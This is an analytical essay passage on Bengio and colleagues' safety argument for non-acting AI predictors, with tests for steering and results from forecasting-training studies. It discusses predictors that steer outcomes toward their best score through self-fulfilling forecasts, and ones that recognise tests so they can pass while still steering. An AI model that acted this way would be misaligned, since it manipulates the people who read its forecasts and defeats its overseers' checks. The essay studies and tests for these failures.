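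They illustrate the scale with a chatbot for mental-health support. To do severe harm to 100 users, a predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is

(10⁻²)^10,000 = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends almost entirely on independence. One network judges all 10,000 messages using the same weights, so a single flaw can affect every judgement. If 1% of predictors share a flaw that makes them misjudge all such messages, at least 1% of predictors are dangerous.

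This matters because steering could have a single cause. A predictor could steer 10,000 readers through the single rule of always picking its best-scoring answer, rather than through 10,000 separate accidents. That rule doesn't lower its score on questions where its answers have no influence.

Bengio and colleagues point out that broad errors should raise the training loss, which would put such a predictor in a worse band. They therefore require training to give some minimum weight to questions about harm. But the penalty may be small. If these questions carry 1% of the weight, and the loss is the squared gap from the posterior, a predictor that understates every risk by 20 percentage points adds only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 to its average loss. Imperfect predictors could easily differ by that much for harmless reasons.

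The paper's appendix replaces independence with a geometric assumption. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per question, and it assumes that harm requires enough of the error to lie in a few particular dimensions. In the simplest case, every direction is equally likely. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter for harm, those 100 contain 1% of the squared error on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that they contain 5% or more is at most about 10⁻⁹⁰.

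Errors in neural networks are unlikely to spread so evenly. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions that hardly affect the loss and are common to a large share of predictors. The influence of a predictor's own answers may be such a direction if few training questions depend on it. Training on questions about the effects of hypothetical answers would help, provided that learning to answer them correctly also makes the predictor honest in the answers it releases.

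They propose training many predictors from different random starting points, sorting them by loss, and searching for dangerous ones in the bands where training tends to end. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. R_shell also concerns networks before training, and a random network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one. Researchers would need indirect methods to sample the rare ones that do, and the paper suggests borrowing some from statistical physics.

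The theorem also doesn't cover the example of the newspaper and the bank. Bengio and colleagues limit the argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, but one published forecast of 0.98 can start a panic. The theorem doesn't cover several predictors whose answers affect one another, either.

Even an honest predictor could exceed the overall limit on harm, because the Guardrail checks each answer separately and small increases can add up. If each answer it allows raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects accumulate, 50 answers raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the honest posterior behind the Guardrail is safe, and the developer has to check this assumption for each use.

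For readers who doubt the limit on C_bad, the paper gives a weaker result that doesn't depend on it. As training brings the predictor closer to the posterior, the system's risk approaches the honest posterior's risk, which is acceptable under the further assumption. The result doesn't show how close a real training run gets to the posterior.

### Tests for steering

A reviewer can test whether a predictor steers by asking it the same question with and without readers. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 25% if nobody reads the forecast. The reviewer asks for a sealed forecast, then for forecasts about two banks with slightly different depositors, which a newspaper will print.

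| Predictor | Sealed forecast | Printed, f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q | Printed, f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-blind, assumes no readers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Honest and self-consistent | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Steers for the best Brier score | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

An honest predictor should change its answer when the chance changes, so a difference between the sealed and printed forecasts doesn't prove steering. Comparing the two banks is more revealing. If f(q) = a + 0.5q, the self-consistent answer is 2a, which rises smoothly as depositors become more nervous. The expected Brier loss is a + (0.5 − 2a)q, so the best-scoring answer stays at 0 until a reaches 0.25 and then jumps to 1. A reviewer who varies a and sees such a jump has good evidence of steering.

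The reviewer can describe the depositors in the question, or write a small program that reads the forecast and draws an outcome with probability f(q). With a program, the reviewer knows the true curve and can measure exactly how far each answer is from a self-consistent one. The reviewer must not use the draws for training or for choosing between models.

Another useful check is to query the predictor for the chance of a run if the newspaper printed 0, 0.4 or 1. If it gives a 20% chance after a forecast of 0, but then forecasts 0, its answers contradict each other. This check doesn't need the true curve, so it works for real events too, but it won't catch a predictor that also gives a false curve.

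The reviewer can test for a preference among self-consistent answers by setting up cases with two of them, as in the example of Rubi and Johannes, where a forecast of either 80% or 30% would come true. In half of the cases the reviewer swaps the event for its opposite, so that the more certain answer is sometimes the higher number and sometimes the lower. A predictor whose choice doesn't depend on its score should pick the more certain answer about half the time. If it did so in 65 or more of 100 independent cases, chance would be a poor explanation, because a fair coin lands heads that often less than 0.2% of the time.

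A developer can test for underspecification directly by training several predictors on the same data from different random starting points and putting each through these tests. If the predictors agree on ordinary questions but disagree on questions whose answers people will read, the data doesn't determine how they treat their own influence. However, ruling out a rare failure takes many runs. If 20 runs produce no predictor that steers, the true rate of steering could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without steering, which few developers of large models could afford.

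A predictor can pass all these tests and still steer. It may recognise the simulated newspaper as a test, or respond to kinds of influence the reviewer didn't test, such as other AI systems that anticipate its answers. A reviewer can make recognition harder by mixing test cases with live questions and making them look alike, but can't rule it out.

The predictor may also be too weak to find the best-scoring answer. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, selection increased the change in the audience only among the more accurate learners. Finding no steering in one model is therefore poor evidence that a more capable successor won't steer, even if the developer trains both on the same data under the same rule.

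## What the restrictions cost in accuracy

All three rules leave the developer with some outcome labels. Outcome blinding withholds only the newest outcomes, and past-only training also withholds the newest text. Losing all outcome labels would reduce accuracy more than any of the rules does, and several groups have measured how much accuracy those labels add.

### What outcome labels are worth

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier loss. It saw each question only once, because repeated passes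 taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast.

The 1,265 test questions all had forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215 on them, and the best training method improved this to 0.199. Adding 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles to the original 10,000, and combining seven answers to each test question, improved it to 0.190. This further gain was only 0.009, some of it may come from combining answers, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so training on all 110,000 questions and combining answers closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

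In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 questions that a program generated from news. The training forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and the test forecasts from February 2025 onwards.

| Trained model | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market prices: 0.151 |
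| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B, not trained to forecast: 0.211 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B, not trained to forecast: 0.226 |

Before this training, Qwen3-32B did hardly better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Much of the gain came from better calibration. On the Metaculus questions, its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. If that gap were the same size at every probability, miscalibration would account for about 0.047 of the loss before training and 0.011 after, and that drop would be roughly half the improvement. This half is easier to maintain with few new labels, because correcting a model's calibration can require adjusting only one or two numbers.

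Gains of 0.025 and 0.068 are not small. For comparison, *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the gap between GPT-4.5 and elite human forecasters at 0.02 on one benchmark in late 2025, though the comparison is loose because the questions were different.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. A program turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 such questions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions was then tested on 302 questions from May to August 2025. It had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size. In a separate experiment with a Llama model, accuracy was still rising when the researchers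 ran out of questions, so the flattening in the Polymarket results may be specific to that setup.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, reports scores on a different scale. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and tested it on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. The score is logarithmic, with 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general model's score. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what happened rose from 65% to 69%. Always answering 18.8%, the rate of "yes" in the previous tournament, would have given 58% on this measure.

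Mantic's figure may be somewhat too high. Mantic's training questions ran to December 2025, months past the test period, and a question about the autumn can reveal what happened in the spring.

In all of these experiments, the training questions had resolved before the trained model existed, so nobody could have reacted to its answers. A developer who sets a cutoff just before release can therefore get the same gains, and would lose them only by banning all outcome labels, whatever their date. Chandak and colleagues nearly followed a strict past-only rule. Their training questions ended in April 2025, the month the starting model's weights came out, but they used 207 questions from July 2025 to choose between designs, which such a rule would forbid.

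### How outcome training can make forecasts worse

The results above come from training methods that worked, but other methods do not. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that reinforcement learning with a proper score should in principle produce calibrated forecasts but in practice degrades calibration. One cause lies in GRPO, a popular method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores.

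This division can defeat a proper score. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model tries two answers, 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, the answer of 1 scores 0.005 above the group's average, and if it doesn't, 0.095 below. The expected advantage of answering 1 is

0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.095 = −0.005,

so training discourages it, as it should. After division by the spread, the advantage is +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, whatever the size of the error. The expected advantage is then 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

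Turtel and colleagues saw this happen in their 14-billion-parameter model. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, 7.9% were in those ranges, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that proper scores share the same best answer but can give different learning signals when data is limited. Chandak and colleagues found that, on open-ended questions, a model rewarded only by a version of the Brier score answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with little confidence received almost no reward. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%. If a developer compares two rules for training data without holding the training method fixed, differences like these may outweigh the effect of the data.

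### Market prices as a substitute for outcomes

A developer who could not use any outcomes could train on other people's forecasts. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, labeled the 512 unresolved Polymarket questions with the most betting with their current prices. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters then came closer to the market's prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did.

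Levy prefers prices because outcomes are noisy. If an event has a 30% chance, a single outcome is a rough guide to that number, with an average squared error of 0.21. A price that is off by five percentage points has a squared error of 0.0025. A developer would have to average the outcomes of 84 events with the same chance to do as well. But the noise in outcomes averages out over many questions, while a consistent bias in a market's prices doesn't.

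To test how much noise hurts, Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. Levy trained one model on the exact answers and another only on the results of coin flips with those chances. The coin-flip model was closer to the exact-answer model in one run, but closer to a model that had learned only the answer format in another. With a model this small, chance variation in the coin flips made a large difference.

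Levy's main result measures agreement with the market, so it doesn't show that the model predicts events well. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports much larger gains after a switch from price labels like Levy's to real outcomes. By then the models were also larger and the search tools better, so the change in labels may explain only part of the difference.

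Price labels also don't keep reactions to the predictor out of training. If a newspaper has printed the forecast q for a bank and traders know how depositors react to forecasts, they will price a run at f(q), the chance of a run after that forecast. A predictor trained on the price then learns f(q), just as it would from periodic retraining on outcomes. Training on prices doesn't reward the predictor for steering outcomes, but it also doesn't protect against a panic in which each forecast makes a run more likely and so raises the next forecast.

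### What newer outcomes add

The accuracy lost to outcome blinding depends on how much a model can learn from fresh outcomes beyond what it learns from old ones. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from fresh outcomes. Each evening a model searches the web and forecasts about 500 events due to resolve the next day. A program stores the forecasts, looks up the results a day later and updates the model. An average of about 36% of the questions over five days had no usable result by then, and the program discarded them.

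They trained three small models this way for eight days and tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day. On a separate set of harder questions, some of the trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

The experiment shows that fresh outcomes work as labels, but not that they work better than old ones. Testing that would have required training a second copy of each model for as long on questions from the year before. Some of the gain may have come from learning to look up betting odds, because the system didn't block prediction markets.

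As long as nobody reads the stored forecasts, this procedure is withheld-prediction training with every answer withheld. It suits questions like tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, where a forecaster can ask thousands of questions whose answers no reader is waiting for. A hospital or a newspaper can hide only a small share of its forecasts. At 20 labels a month, the new data would add almost nothing to a stock of 10,000 old questions and would mainly be useful for detecting that something has changed.

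### What an ageing predictor loses

A predictor's knowledge goes out of date, as Zhang and Stadie's tests showed, and past-only training stops the developer from updating it. How quickly it goes out of date depends on the subject. Suppose the true chance of a typical event drifts five percentage points a year from the predictor's estimate. The extra Brier loss is the square of the gap, so it is 0.0025 after one year, 0.01 after two and 0.04 after four. After about three years, the loss would equal the 0.025 that the 14-billion-parameter model gained from outcome training. The loss is small in the first year, so a developer under a past-only rule can wait before asking for a later cutoff.

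Past-only training restricts the data used to set the model's weights, but not the text the model may read when it answers a question. Chandak and colleagues gave models the five most relevant passages from news articles published at least a month before each question resolved. This raised accuracy by 9% to 18%, depending on the model, and providing more than five passages helped little further.

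In Mantic's experiment, research and forecasting tools helped gpt-oss-120b more than training did. Without the tools, the model gained only about 3 points from training instead of 7, and never reached the score that the untrained model had with them. The tools supplied current information but also included a way to combine several scenarios into one forecast, so the advantage didn't come from current information alone. Still, a developer who had to choose between new labels and new documents would probably do better with the documents.

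The most useful current document may be someone else's forecast. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to search for evidence and then forecast Polymarket questions on which the market was still undecided. They hid the market price and tested the model on 265 later questions. Its average loss was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and Afifi and colleagues present this as beating the leading models. But the difference in total loss over the 265 questions is only about half a point, and one confident mistake can add nearly a full point. Answering 50% every time would have given an average loss of 0.25, better than either model.

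When the models were given the market price, their scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, close to the market's own 0.189. Hiding the price worsened scores by 0.055 to 0.075 for the leading commercial models and by about 0.04 for the 35-billion-parameter model. These changes were several times the size of any training effect the researchers measured.

Current documents can also bring back the reactions that a cutoff kept out of training. If the newspaper's model reads how often runs followed its last forecasts and answers with that rate, its forecasts go through the same steps as they would under periodic retraining, even though its weights never change. A developer who chose the cutoff to exclude old self-fulfilling forecasts would also have to keep them out of the documents the model reads.

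We can learn little from the results so far about a cutoff set decades back. The models in these experiments were recent, and the larger models that Chandak and colleagues used for comparison also had cutoffs before the test period, so none had the advantage of training on text from that period. A very early cutoff removes recent knowledge and also leaves less text to train on. TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, could explain only about a fifth of earlier events, and giving it current news articles wouldn't fix that.

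A researcher could separate the two losses by training models of one size on equal amounts of text with different cutoffs, then asking them all the same questions about recent events, with and without current documents. The yearly copies of ChronoGPT nearly fit this design, but each later copy was also trained on more text. If documents closed most of the accuracy gap between the 2009 and 2024 copies, the 2009 copy would mainly lack facts. If they didn't, it would also be worse at making sense of the documents.

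### What consequence invariance gives up

Bengio and colleagues argue that their rule does not, in principle, reduce predictive power, because the predictor is still allowed to learn about consequences and its answers approach those of an ideal reasoner as data and computation grow.

That claim is about a limit, but a developer has a fixed budget, and the claim doesn't establish how a predictor trained under the rule would compare with an ordinary one after the same amount of computation. Even the ideal reasoner can be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is bad. The design also depends on a program that marks each record as an observation or as somebody's claim, and so far that program exists only as a list of requirements.

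The forecasting experiments give some indirect evidence that the rule reduces accuracy little. In *Future-as-Label*, the reward depended only on outcomes that had already been recorded. Turtel and colleagues note that maximising this reward amounts, on average, to maximising the probability the model gives to recorded outcomes. Nothing that happened after an answer was released could affect the reward, so this kind of reinforcement learning seems compatible with the central rule, although LawZero plans to train its predictor differently. They also used no validation set and didn't pick the best of several saved versions. Qwen3-32B's Brier score on the Metaculus questions still improved, falling by 0.068, so a ban on choosing versions by their live results would not have reduced accuracy there.

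The experiments don't measure how much accuracy a predictor would lose by starting from random weights, as LawZero intends, because every model in them began as a fully trained language model. Withholding uncertain or dangerous answers could also reduce accuracy. If a predictor with an average loss of 0.15 withheld one answer in ten at random, and readers assumed 50% for those answers, the average loss would rise to 0.16. The rise would be smaller if the predictor mainly withheld the answers it was least sure of.

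### Whether a predictor can learn causes without acting

Critics of non-acting predictors object that observation alone can't reveal causes. If two things tend to occur together, either may cause the other, something else may cause both, or the way the records were collected may link them. A scientist finds out which by changing one thing and watching the other. The critics conclude that a predictor that never acts will be worse at science than a system that learns by trial and error, and that laboratories that follow LawZero will fall behind.

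The first half of this objection is right. Suppose a newspaper prints a 0.7 probability of a run for every bank with weak accounts and 0.1 for every sound bank, and runs follow at exactly those rates. In one theory, weak accounts cause the runs and the forecasts make no difference. In another, depositors know nothing about the accounts and believe the paper. Both theories predict the same records, so a predictor that starts by giving them equal probability will still do so after a million more records. Now suppose someone asks how likely a run would be if the paper printed 0.1 for a weak bank. The first theory implies 70% and the second 10%, so the predictor can only answer with their average, 40%.

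However, a misprint would help the predictor decide between the theories without the predictor having to vary the forecast itself. If the paper prints 0.1 for a weak bank by mistake and a run follows, the run was seven times as likely under the first theory as under the second, so the first theory's probability rises from 50% to 87.5%. A second such misprint and run would raise it to 98%.

People have long created records of this kind in clinical trials, laboratory experiments and pilot schemes. Bengio and colleagues plan to include medical studies and replicated measurements in the dataset as direct observations, so that the predictor can use them to weigh competing published theories.

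When the evidence is tied between two theories, the predictor can report the tie. In the newspaper example, answering 40% adds 0.09 to the expected Brier loss if the first theory is true, while picking one of the two theories at random would add 0.18 on average. An editor who has to decide what to print would still prefer to know which theory is true, but reporting 40% at least doesn't hide how little the records show.

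Looking things up is a milder kind of action, because it changes what a forecaster knows but not what happens. In the experiments by Afifi and colleagues, most of the improvement in calibration probably didn't depend on letting the model gather its own evidence during training. They attribute their model's improvement to learning how to search, and training with search cut its calibration error by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. But with search switched off and the market price still hidden, training cut the error by 39%, from 0.170 to 0.103.

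The objection is strongest for questions that nobody has tested by experiment, such as how depositors respond to forecasts from a new and unusually accurate AI system. A system that acts can choose the experiment that would teach it most. If each yes-or-no experiment ruled out half of the remaining theories, ten could be enough to narrow 1,000 theories to one. A predictor that waits for informative events to happen by chance might never see any.

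People can make that choice with the predictor's help. They ask it what each theory implies for several possible experiments, run the one for which the theories' predictions differ most, and include the result in the next question. The predictor doesn't need retraining, because it answers from the facts in the question. The drawback is then mostly delay. A few days of human planning hardly matter in a two-year clinical trial. But in software testing, where a program can run thousands of experiments a day, a developer who waits for people to approve each one would be far slower than a competitor who doesn't.
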